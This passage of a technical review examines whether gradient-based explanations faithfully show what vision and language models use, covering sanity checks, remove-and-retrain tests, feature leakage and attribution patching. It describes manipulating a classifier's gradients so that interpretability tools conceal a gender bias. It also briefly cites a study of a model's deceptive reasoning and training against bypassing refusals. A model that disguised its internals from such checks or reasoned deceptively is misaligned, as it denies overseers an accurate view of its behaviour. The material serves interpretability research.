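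The stopping rule probably makes a large difference, since Helland and VanHoudnos got recognisable objects from noise when they followed the gradients of adversarially trained networks for much longer. The samples show that even quite robust networks are confident about images that mean nothing to people, but that doesn't establish that the networks' gradients at real photographs are illegible.

### What would settle the question

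| Network | Source | Robust? | Legible? | Main limit as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained at 1/255 | Aggarwal and colleagues | Weakly | Yes, by eye | It had robust training |
| ResNet-18 aligned with diffusion scores | Ganz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Legibility test resembles an attack |
| Vision transformer aligned with class averages | Ganz and colleagues | Barely | More than standard | Some robustness to short attacks |
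| Face classifier with negative label smoothing | Smith, Torp and Breuer | Barely | Yes, in four pictures | Numerical advantage on only one of two datasets |
| 1-Lipschitz | Serrurier and colleagues | Yes, by design | Yes | Size of the guarantee varies |
| B-cos | *B-cos Networks* | Open | Explanation, by design | Explanation isn't the gradient |
| Skin-lesion classifier, budget of 8 or more | Margeloiu and colleagues | Probably | No, very noisy | A few images, judged by eye |
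| Classifier that calls everything a ship | Helland and VanHoudnos | Yes | No | Useless as a classifier |
| CIFAR-10 classifier with 43.2% accuracy under attack | *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* | Yes | Not from noise | Gradients at photographs untested |

To show decisively that legible gradients don't require robustness, researchers would need an accurate network that keeps almost no accuracy under strong attacks, even at very small budgets in both norms. People who didn't know which network they were looking at would have to find its raw gradients on new photographs as readable as a robust network's. They should also be able to tell which class the gradients were computed for, which would rule out gradients that only trace edges. The result would need to hold across several datasets and random seeds.

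Robustness is not sufficient for legible gradients, because a feature can be strong enough to survive an attack without being recognisable to people. In an artificial example, a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, is multiplied by 0.1, then added to every image of one class and subtracted from every image of the other. If a linear classifier uses the original pattern as its weights, this change contributes about +307 or −307 to its score. The photograph typically contributes no more than about 55 in either direction, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by at most 96. The classifier is therefore accurate and robust, but its gradient is the random pattern, which looks like noise.

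Ordinary photographs contain no such planted pattern, so we don't yet know whether a classifier of real photographs can behave the same way. It would have to be accurate, withstand AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets, and still have gradients that people couldn't read, whatever the random seed.

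## Do legible gradients show what the model uses?

The gradient of the classifier with the planted pattern looks like noise but describes the classifier exactly. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the network, even though they look convincing. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately from legibility, and such tests are hard to design because nobody knows in advance what a deep network uses.

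*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) sorts tests of attribution methods into sanity checks, tests of whether a map highlights the right part of the image, and tests that change the image and record the effect on the network's output. A map that highlights the object can still be unfaithful. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, for example, a faithful map should highlight the grass.

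### Random weights and random labels

Besides the sanity check with random weights, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second one, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the explanation method can't be revealing anything about how images relate to their labels.

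Raw gradients and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results in both checks. The outline of the digit or bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input, but the signs of the attributions changed. When the researchers randomised weights from the top layer down, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, but it stayed high if they took absolute values first. A saliency map that shows only absolute values therefore hides much of the change.

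The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Both methods passed on these tasks, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either.

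### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls. But a network may fail on such images because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deleted a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels deleted reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

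Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, where lower accuracy means a better map.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and removed features in the order of a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

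These are the results for photographs of food and birds after removing the top 90% of pixels:

| Ranking | Food-101 accuracy | Birdsnap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| Raw gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
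| SmoothGrad, gradients squared before averaging | 8.3% | 12.4% |

Every standard method did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which is meant to clean up the raw gradient, did worse than the raw gradient itself, but squaring the gradients before averaging them turned it from the worst method into the best.

I think the poor result for the raw gradient is mostly about signs.

The ranking above runs from the most positive gradient to the most negative, so removing the top 90% leaves the most negative 10%. On Food-101, networks trained on only those pixels reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the most positive 10% and 68.1% for a random 10%. Pixels with strongly negative gradients were about as informative as those with strongly positive ones, and ranking them last made the gradient look worse than a random ranking. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient's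 absolute value, as most saliency maps do, the raw gradient slightly beat the random ranking.

ROAR has its own bias, which favours maps whose highest-ranked pixels clump together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted 90% of each bird photograph, with the pixels chosen without using a network. A new network trained on what remained reached 62.0% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 5.3% when they formed a single rectangle, because it can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but not a large hole. Blurring a map makes its highest-ranked pixels clump together, so it should improve the ROAR score even though it adds no information about the network, and it did so in 76 of 81 comparisons.

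The bias also affects ROAD, a variant of ROAR, where blurring helped in 78 of 81 comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD to check that their smoothing block didn't make explanations less faithful. If the block also makes the maps blurrier, a good ROAD score is weak evidence that the explanations are still as faithful.

### DiffROAR on four datasets

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with larger gradients matter more than pixels with smaller ones. The result was DiffROAR, the score that Gong and colleagues later used. For each k, one new network sees only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and another only the k% with the smallest, with the rest set to zero:

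DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for predicting the label than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues varied k from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
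| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

The results held for loss gradients, under different retraining settings, and when random noise replaced the deleted pixels. Without retraining, they were inconsistent across networks.

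The advantage of robust networks is better established than the negative scores of standard ones. At k = 20% on CIFAR-10, a standard DenseNet121 scored about −5%, but an InceptionV3 scored about 2% and a VGG11 about 1%. Adversarial training with a budget of 6/255 raised all three to about 15%. Results from Hooker and colleagues also suggest that standard networks don't always score below zero. On Food-101, pixels with large gradients of either sign were more informative than random pixels, and those with small gradients were slightly less informative than random pixels, which would probably give a positive DiffROAR score.

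The shape of the masks may explain some of the negative scores. If a standard network's largest gradients cluster together and its smallest are scattered, the bottom k% would give the new network a coarse view of the whole image. But shape alone can't easily explain the robust networks' high scores. A blurred random map would score about zero, because its top and bottom pixels would form similar shapes.

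Shah and colleagues found that larger budgets raised the score on all four datasets, whereas in Gong and colleagues' study the score peaked at the smallest maximum-norm budget, 0.01, and was lower at 0.05. These findings are compatible if the score peaks somewhere between those two budgets, since 6/255 is about 0.024. But the studies also used different datasets and networks.

### A dataset with a known answer

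Shah and colleagues then built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which only one part of each image can help with classification. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square patch with two diagonals. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. When the researchers blanked out the null block, almost no predictions changed. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. This held for a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits.

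The researchers suspected that the gradients highlighted the null block because the digit appears there in other images, an effect they call *feature leakage*. They tested this by always putting the digit at the top, and the standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. The null block was as uninformative as before, so the change must have come from fixing the digit's position.

Convolutional networks trained with the digit on top were only about 55% accurate when it was at the bottom. They had learned to rely on the digit's position, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

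In this test, robust training mostly prevented leakage, but using explanation methods that produce better-looking maps did not. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and two other methods all highlighted the null block in standard networks. In robust networks, they highlighted only the digit, except for one method on the ResNet-18.

Occlusion, one of the leaking methods, covers part of the image and records how the output changes, without using a gradient. If covering part of the null block changes the output, the network's score must depend on that block to some extent. This is consistent with the blanking test, which recorded only the predicted class, because a patch can change the score without changing the class. We can safely conclude that the null block almost never decides the class, but not that the network ignores it.

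Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) interpret leakage differently in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They found that Integrated Gradients highlighted the null block in their own BlockMNIST network, and concluded that the network was wrongly using the block to make its decisions. They edited the weights so that the network responded to an image with the block as it did to the same image without it. Their leakage score fell from 3.60 to 2.42, while accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%.

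The edit shows that the patch affected the network's internal activations, but not that it affected the classification. Shah and colleagues had warned that people could easily mistake leakage for evidence that the patch matters. Their blanking test is more direct evidence of what affects the classification.

### Ten numbers

A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers, nine of which are zero. The remaining one is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. It can be in any of the first five positions, so the last five numbers are always zero.

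Let s be the sum of the first five numbers. Up to a constant factor, the standard network in the analysis by Shah and colleagues computes

f(x) = max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s)

Since s is always +1 or −1, the network is always right. But its gradient is equally large at each of the first five positions, wherever the non-zero number is, and zero at the last five.

The theorem extends this to blocks of numbers with a little noise. It covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Under certain conditions, gradient descent trains such a network into a classifier that separates the classes with the largest margin. According to the theorem, at least one classifier with this margin has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal could have been and zero in the others. In experiments on the ten-number inputs, standard networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted.

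The same architecture, trained against changes of up to 0.35 in every number, had a large gradient only at the position of the non-zero number. Shah and colleagues have no proof for this case, but they conjecture that adversarial training leads to a network like

f(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1)], with i from 1 to 5

Here a number has no effect until its size exceeds ⅓, so the gradient is zero wherever the input is zero.

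Robust training favours such thresholds because ignoring small values stops an attacker from adding up small changes in several places. For example, suppose an input has +1 in the first position and an attacker lowers each of the first five numbers by 0.35. In the standard network, s falls from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the answer flips. In the thresholded network, the first number contributes 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95 and the other four subtract 0.05 each, so the score is 0.75 and the answer stays the same.

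The conjecture can't be exactly right, because it is meant for budgets close to 0.5 but fails at 0.45. There the score would be 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which is wrong, while a network with thresholds at ½ would still be right. But that network would also have a zero gradient wherever the input is zero, so the explanation of why leakage disappears still works.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for data that form k clusters, with centres at right angles to one another and several clusters in each of two classes. Gradient descent on these data makes each hidden unit's weights approximate an average of the cluster centres. A perturbation of order √(d/k), where d is the number of input values, can then fool the network, whereas a network that detects each cluster separately could withstand perturbations of order √d.

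They also proved that ordinary training produces the more robust network if the labels specify the cluster and not just the class. They studied robustness, not gradients, but a network that averages features should leak much like the one that adds up five numbers. If so, more detailed labels might reduce leakage without adversarial training.

### Which objections BlockMNIST answers

A high ROAR or DiffROAR score shows that the selected pixels help a new network predict the label, but not that the original network used them. Song and colleagues construct an extreme example with two random bits, the first of which is the label. A map that always ranks the first bit highest gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information about the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their scores rely on the assumption that the retrained network learns the same features as the original.

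BlockMNIST largely avoids this problem. Only the digit predicts the label, and the blanking test examines the original network directly.

Masking also causes a problem by changing the images. Retraining adds the altered images to the model's training data, but the position of the missing pixels can reveal the class, as Song and colleagues note in discussing earlier work. On BlockMNIST, researchers can look at the gradient without masking anything. The blanking test alters the image without retraining, but it changed almost no predictions, so the alteration can't have done much harm.

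The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, but the ResNet-18 showed the same leakage, and fixing the digit's position stopped it. This suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to shallow networks.

We can't infer from BlockMNIST how much leakage there is in photographs, where objects vary in size and pose and can appear almost anywhere. On BlockMNIST, leakage appears as faint digit-like shapes in the null block, not as noise. In a photograph, traces of many possible objects in many positions might overlap and look like noise, but that is a guess. The results also may not carry over to other kinds of data. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training can make explanations less faithful in domains where robust features don't match patterns that people perceive.

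### Accurate or misleading?

Ilyas and colleagues think a noisy gradient accurately describes a network that uses patterns people can't see. Shah and colleagues argue that a standard network's gradient misrepresents what the network uses. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "uses" has two meanings.

In the ten-number example, suppose the +1 is in the first position. Changing the third number from 0 to −1 would lower the standard network's score from 2 to 0. The gradient correctly shows this sensitivity, but the third number is zero and isn't why the network classifies this input as positive. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to what produced the score.

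Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem here, because every irrelevant input value is zero. This doesn't work on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright pixels.

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is also compatible with both claims. It showed that the gradient contains patterns the standard network responds to, but not that those patterns were in the original photograph. A gradient that picks up features from other images would produce the same result.

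The DiffROAR scores don't refute Ilyas and colleagues either. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels may be useful to a network that sees the whole image but disappear when 90% of the pixels are missing. The pixels with the largest gradients could then score badly even if the original network relied on them.

The evidence is more consistent for robust networks, whose gradients are more legible, score higher on DiffROAR and highlight the correct block on BlockMNIST. But their legibility doesn't make them faithful. In the ten-number example, the gradient is more informative because the thresholds remove the network's sensitivity to absent features. A map can also look good for unrelated reasons, as when another network's gradients explained a standard network better than its own did.

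### A test on photographs

Researchers could test how much of the gradient noise in photographs is leakage by pasting cut-out animals onto backgrounds chosen independently of the class. The animal would always be in the same place in one training set and in random places in another. If leakage causes most of the background noise, a standard network's background gradients should be much weaker when the position is fixed. If they are equally strong in both cases, leakage from other positions can't be the main cause.

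A second experiment would test individual photographs. Researchers would replace a highlighted patch of background with background from another photograph, then paste part of another animal into the same place. After each change, they would record how much the gap between the top two logits changed, because the predicted class can stay the same even when the score changes a lot. If only the animal part had much effect, the gradient was showing sensitivity to something absent from the original photograph. If the new background also had a large effect, the network was using what was already there.

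Neither experiment would explain noise on the animal itself. To test that, researchers could reuse the images that Ilyas and colleagues generated to match a robust network's activations. These images retain mainly robust features. Researchers would show them to the original standard network and measure how far the score for the correct class falls, then do the same with random changes of equal size to the original photographs. If the score fell much further for the generated images, that would suggest the network had been relying on faint patterns in the photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. A similar fall in both cases would count against their explanation.

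The replacement test could also show whether Margeloiu and colleagues' skin-lesion networks used the hairs that some of their maps highlighted. Researchers would replace the hairs with clean skin and measure how much the score changes.

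## Gradient explanations in language and vision-language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "nurse" and "doctor". The model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Researchers take the gradient with respect to these embeddings, so it describes how the output responds to small changes in a space where almost no point corresponds to a token.

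Researchers then have to combine the derivatives for a token into one score. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for explaining language models, uses the Euclidean length of the token's gradient. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the results, which is the text version of gradient times input. The two scores can differ greatly. If the embedding is (4, −3) and the gradient is (3, 4), the length is 5 but the product is 12 − 12 = 0. The product estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero, which doesn't correspond to a word. Ding and Koehn found that the length worked much worse than the product in preliminary tests.

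HotFlip, an attack included in the toolkit, estimates the effect of a change that can actually happen. If a token has embedding e and its replacement has embedding e′, the predicted change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

Anyone can check the prediction by swapping the word and running the model again.

Highlighted words don't form a recognisable shape, so text has no direct counterpart to an image gradient that looks like a dog. The nearest equivalent is an explanation that matches the reasons people give. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) measured this match for Integrated Gradients in eight models that judge how one sentence relates to another. Explanations from the larger versions of three transformers tended to match people's reasons less than those from the smaller versions, and accuracy didn't predict the match. But this tests only whether explanations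 are plausible. To test whether they are faithful to the model, researchers have to change the text or the model's internal activations and observe the effect on the output.

### Tests of token saliency

Ding and Koehn used grammar to decide which words an explanation should treat as important. When a language model chooses between "is" and "are", the explanation should score a noun with the same number as the chosen verb higher than any noun with the other number. They replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only number or gender, so that other reasons for choosing a word wouldn't affect the scores.

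They also tested two kinds of consistency. An explanation should hardly change if "nun" becomes "woman" in a sentence where only gender matters, or if a smaller network trained to imitate the model takes its place. These are some of the results for a 16-layer transformer:

| | Number test passed, news text | Gender test passed, long documents | Correlation after swapping words | Correlation with a 4-layer imitation |
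|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 55% | 67% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 84% | 96% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73% | 83% | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The word-swap column comes from template sentences about gender, and the last column comes from the news text. On the number test, the raw gradient did about as well as random scores. But SmoothGrad's lead didn't hold in every architecture. In a QRNN, an older recurrent network, SmoothGrad passed 79% of the template gender tests, compared with 24% for the raw gradient. Its correlation after word swaps, however, was only about 0.2, compared with 0.57 for the raw gradient.

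Consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation that ignored the model would be perfectly consistent. Masking the highlighted words is a more direct test, but it creates text unlike anything in the training data. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give the example of a film review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 99% to 72%. Masking two more words, which left only "words", raised it back to 95%.

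*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) tested how explanations respond to adversarial inputs. The raw gradient and Integrated Gradients weren't sensitive enough. Gradient times input did better, as did LIME and SHAP, which need no gradients.

### Misleading gradients with accurate predictions

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built text classifiers with deliberately misleading gradients. They combined a BERT-based classifier, f, with a small second network, g, which they called the "facade". They trained g to put a large share of its gradient on a chosen token, such as the first word, while giving every class the same score. Adding the outputs, f + g, gives a model whose predictions come from f and whose gradients come mostly from g. They could also interleave the weights of f and g to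 form a single network.

Adding the same function to every logit wouldn't have worked, because Wang and colleagues took gradients of the loss, which such a shift doesn't change. The facade needs differences between the classes that are tiny but have large gradients. This may be easier with text than with images, because g has to stay neutral only at the embeddings of real tokens and can take any value between them.

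The merged models lost almost no accuracy, and their predictions matched the originals' 99% of the time on sentiment and 98% on sentence relations. The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, before and after merging.

| Task | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8% → 100% | 8% → 98% | 2% → 3% |
| Relation between sentences | 1% → 98% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 3% |
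| Question answering | 1% → 49% | 0% → 63% | 6% → 6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 6% → 97% | 6% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

SmoothGrad failed too, because averaging gradients over slightly noisy inputs didn't remove the misleading ones. Integrated Gradients was more reliable because its attributions have to add up to the change in output along its path. The facade's output hardly changes, so its gradients largely cancel. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 48% of sentences. Gradient penalties are usually used to make gradients more readable, but here the penalty made the classifier's gradients easier for the facade's to outweigh.

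Wang and colleagues trained the biography classifier on data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare, so it relied on gender. They then tested whether merging could conceal this reliance. Before merging, pronouns such as "he" and "her" received 15% more of the raw gradient than the average token. After merging with a facade that directed attention to words like "the" and "of", they received 56% less than average. With Integrated Gradients, pronouns stayed well above average after merging.

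This worst case shows that accurate predictions put almost no constraint on the gradient, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Actually swapping words exposed the problem, because HotFlip first replaced words that hardly affected the prediction.

### From words to components

Researchers who study large language models often want to know which internal parts produce a behaviour, rather than which words. Suppose a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". **Activation patching** tests whether a given attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, matters for choosing "Mary":

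1. Run the model on this prompt and on a second one with the names changed, and save the head's activation in each, a and a′.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace a with a′.
3. Let all later layers recompute, and record the change in a score M, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

The result is the true effect of the swap, Δ = M(a′) − M(a). It takes a separate run for every component and every prompt, which is expensive when a model has tens of thousands of components per layer. **Attribution patching** replaces all these runs with one backward pass, by assuming that M is linear between the two activations:

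Δ ≈ ∇ₐM · (a′ − a)

This is the HotFlip formula applied inside the network. *The Point of No Return* (2026), for example, uses it to rank attention heads by how much replacing each head's activations with those from an honest line of reasoning would change a deceptive one.

The formula makes gradient faithfulness measurable. There is no need to ask whether the gradient looks right, because activation patching gives the answer it is supposed to predict. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

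Δ − ∇ₐM · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder, with δ = a′ − a

where H contains the second derivatives of M. The error therefore depends on how much the function bends over the whole swap, which can be a large move.

One cause of error is saturation, which Integrated Gradients was designed to solve. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. If the swap changes s from 10 to −10, the share falls from almost 1 to almost 0. But the slope at s = 10 is 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.0009.

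Another problem is *cancellation*. If a component raises the score by 5 along one route through the network and lowers it by 4.9 along another, its true effect is +0.1. Underestimating the first route's effect by just 4% makes the estimated total −0.1.

### Corrections and how well they work

AtP*, a variant by János Kramár and colleagues, targets these two failures. It recomputes the attention shares exactly instead of assuming they are linear, and it blocks the gradient at different layers in turn so that opposing effects along different routes don't always cancel.

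A second correction borrows from Integrated Gradients and averages the gradient along the path from a to a′. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version called EAP-IG to find circuits, the sets of connected components behind a behaviour. Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ, either once or in several smaller steps. In the saturation example, these methods give:

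| Method | Estimated change in attention |
|---|---|
| True effect | −0.9999 |
| Attribution patching | −0.0009 |
| One second-order correction | −0.010 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.86 |
| Average gradient at ten points along the path | −0.998 |

A single second-order correction hardly helps, because a saturated curve has almost no curvature at the starting point either.

According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), relevance patching (RelP) keeps the attribution patching formula and the network's outputs but modifies the backward pass, treating some quantities as constants when computing the gradient. The result is no longer the model's gradient. Guided Backpropagation also modifies the backward pass, and its maps hardly depended on the model, so rules like RelP's need to be checked against the effects of actually swapping activations.

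Zhang and Wang checked several methods this way on 14 combinations of model and task. Their error measure takes the five components with the largest true effects and divides the average error by the range of true effects. Attribution patching's error ran from 7% to 69%. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Average over ten points | GIM |
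|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% | 55% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | too expensive | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% | too expensive | 90% |

GIM, which adjusts how gradients flow through softmax, did worse than no correction in every row of the table, though its designers meant it for connections between components rather than single components. Zhang and Wang left out AtP* and RelP because they work at a different level of detail.

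The errors on facts are puzzling because averaging the gradient over enough points must give the true effect exactly. An error of 41% means either that the function changes too abruptly for ten points to capture or that the estimate and the true effect measure slightly different swaps.

Estimates of effect size can be inaccurate but still useful for ranking. On Gemma-2-2B's facts task, the rank correlation with the true effects (Kendall's τ) was 0.72 despite the 52% error. On Pythia-410M, it was only 0.35. Individual mistakes can also matter. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the 7th-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

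The errors are systematic, so some of them can be corrected. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example. The estimates for these components also tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove the error. The paper's method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time for exact measurements of the components that looked most important.

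In some models the approximation fails. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. For changes to directions in the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the true effect was negative.

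### Adversarially trained text classifiers

If robust training made these functions bend less, gradients should better predict the effects of real changes to the input. In the most relevant experiment on text, Li, He and colleagues (*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, 2023) fine-tuned BERT with a gradient penalty and with virtual adversarial training. Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to the embeddings that alters the output most, and penalises the resulting change in output. They also trained the model's attention to match its Integrated Gradients scores.

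They used two masking tests. *Comprehensiveness* is high if removing the top-ranked words lowers the predicted class's probability a lot, and *sufficiency* is high if keeping only those words preserves it. With gradient times input, sufficiency rose on all six datasets. But on several of them it also rose sharply for words ranked at random, from 0.16 to 0.52 in one case, so part of the gain says nothing about the explanations. Subtracting the random score gives a fairer comparison:

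| Dataset | Sufficiency above random, standard → new training | Comprehensiveness above random, standard → new training |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.02 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.21 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.01 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.14 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Amazon, pantry | 0.03 → −0.01 | 0.05 → 0.01 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.02 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.02 |

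The improvement is clear on the first three datasets and small or absent on the Amazon reviews. On SST, Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the training separately, using DeepLift, a method that compares activations with a reference input. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.17 without the two robustness terms, but only to 0.44 without the attention training. The robustness terms seem to account for most of the improvement, although this test didn't include the plain gradient.

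Crothers and colleagues reached the more negative conclusion that adversarial training had no consistent effect on the fidelity of Integrated Gradients explanations. They studied 32 BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on attacked text, where the attacks changed characters or words instead of embeddings. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words that must be masked, starting with the highest-ranked, before the prediction changes.

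On unattacked text, however, their fidelity scores rose in all 16 classifiers of toxic comments, by between 11 and 82 points, and moved by less than 4 points in the 16 classifiers of film reviews and climate tweets. The large gains may have little to do with better explanations. Deleting words from a polite comment shouldn't make it toxic, and before adversarial training, one RoBERTa classifier's label stayed the same for 86% of comments no matter how many words were masked. A higher score may just mean that the adversarially trained classifier labels a row of masked words as toxic. Crothers and colleagues advise against using masking scores to compare different models, and their advice also applies to the gains in the table above.

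Other studies address related questions. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports higher faithfulness scores after adversarial training, but for LIME explanations rather than gradients. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, train classifiers to give replaced words and their synonyms similar importance, so the more consistent explanations are partly a direct result of the training objective. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, perturb attention scores during training and report that attention then correlates better with gradients, although two explanations can agree without either being faithful.

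### Generative language models

Developers also use adversarial training on models that generate text, mainly to stop users from bypassing the models' refusals. Searching over real tokens is slow, so the training usually perturbs continuous values instead. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses perturbations of the embeddings. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes latent adversarial training as applying the usual adversarial training objective to the hidden activations at a chosen layer.

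To first order, this penalises the gradient at that layer, so it might make attribution patching more accurate. But the penalty acts only within a distance ε of each activation, and replacing an activation with the one from another prompt can change it by much more than ε.

No one seems to have published a test of whether either kind of training makes a generative model's gradients more faithful or more readable. The closest study, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), examined activations in Llama-2-7B-chat. After latent adversarial training, two directions captured about 75% of the variation in the activation differences associated with refusal, more than in the comparison models. A more compact representation could be easier to study, but this result isn't evidence about gradients. A simple, direct test would be to compare attribution patching with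 activation patching in the same model before and after the training.

### Robust CLIP

The closest large-scale evidence on legibility comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with adversarial training and computed the gradient of the image-text match score with respect to the pixels. They describe the standard model's gradients as completely meaningless and the fine-tuned model's as better aligned with the text. With the fine-tuned model, they could generate images from a written prompt by changing pixels directly, without a separate image generator.

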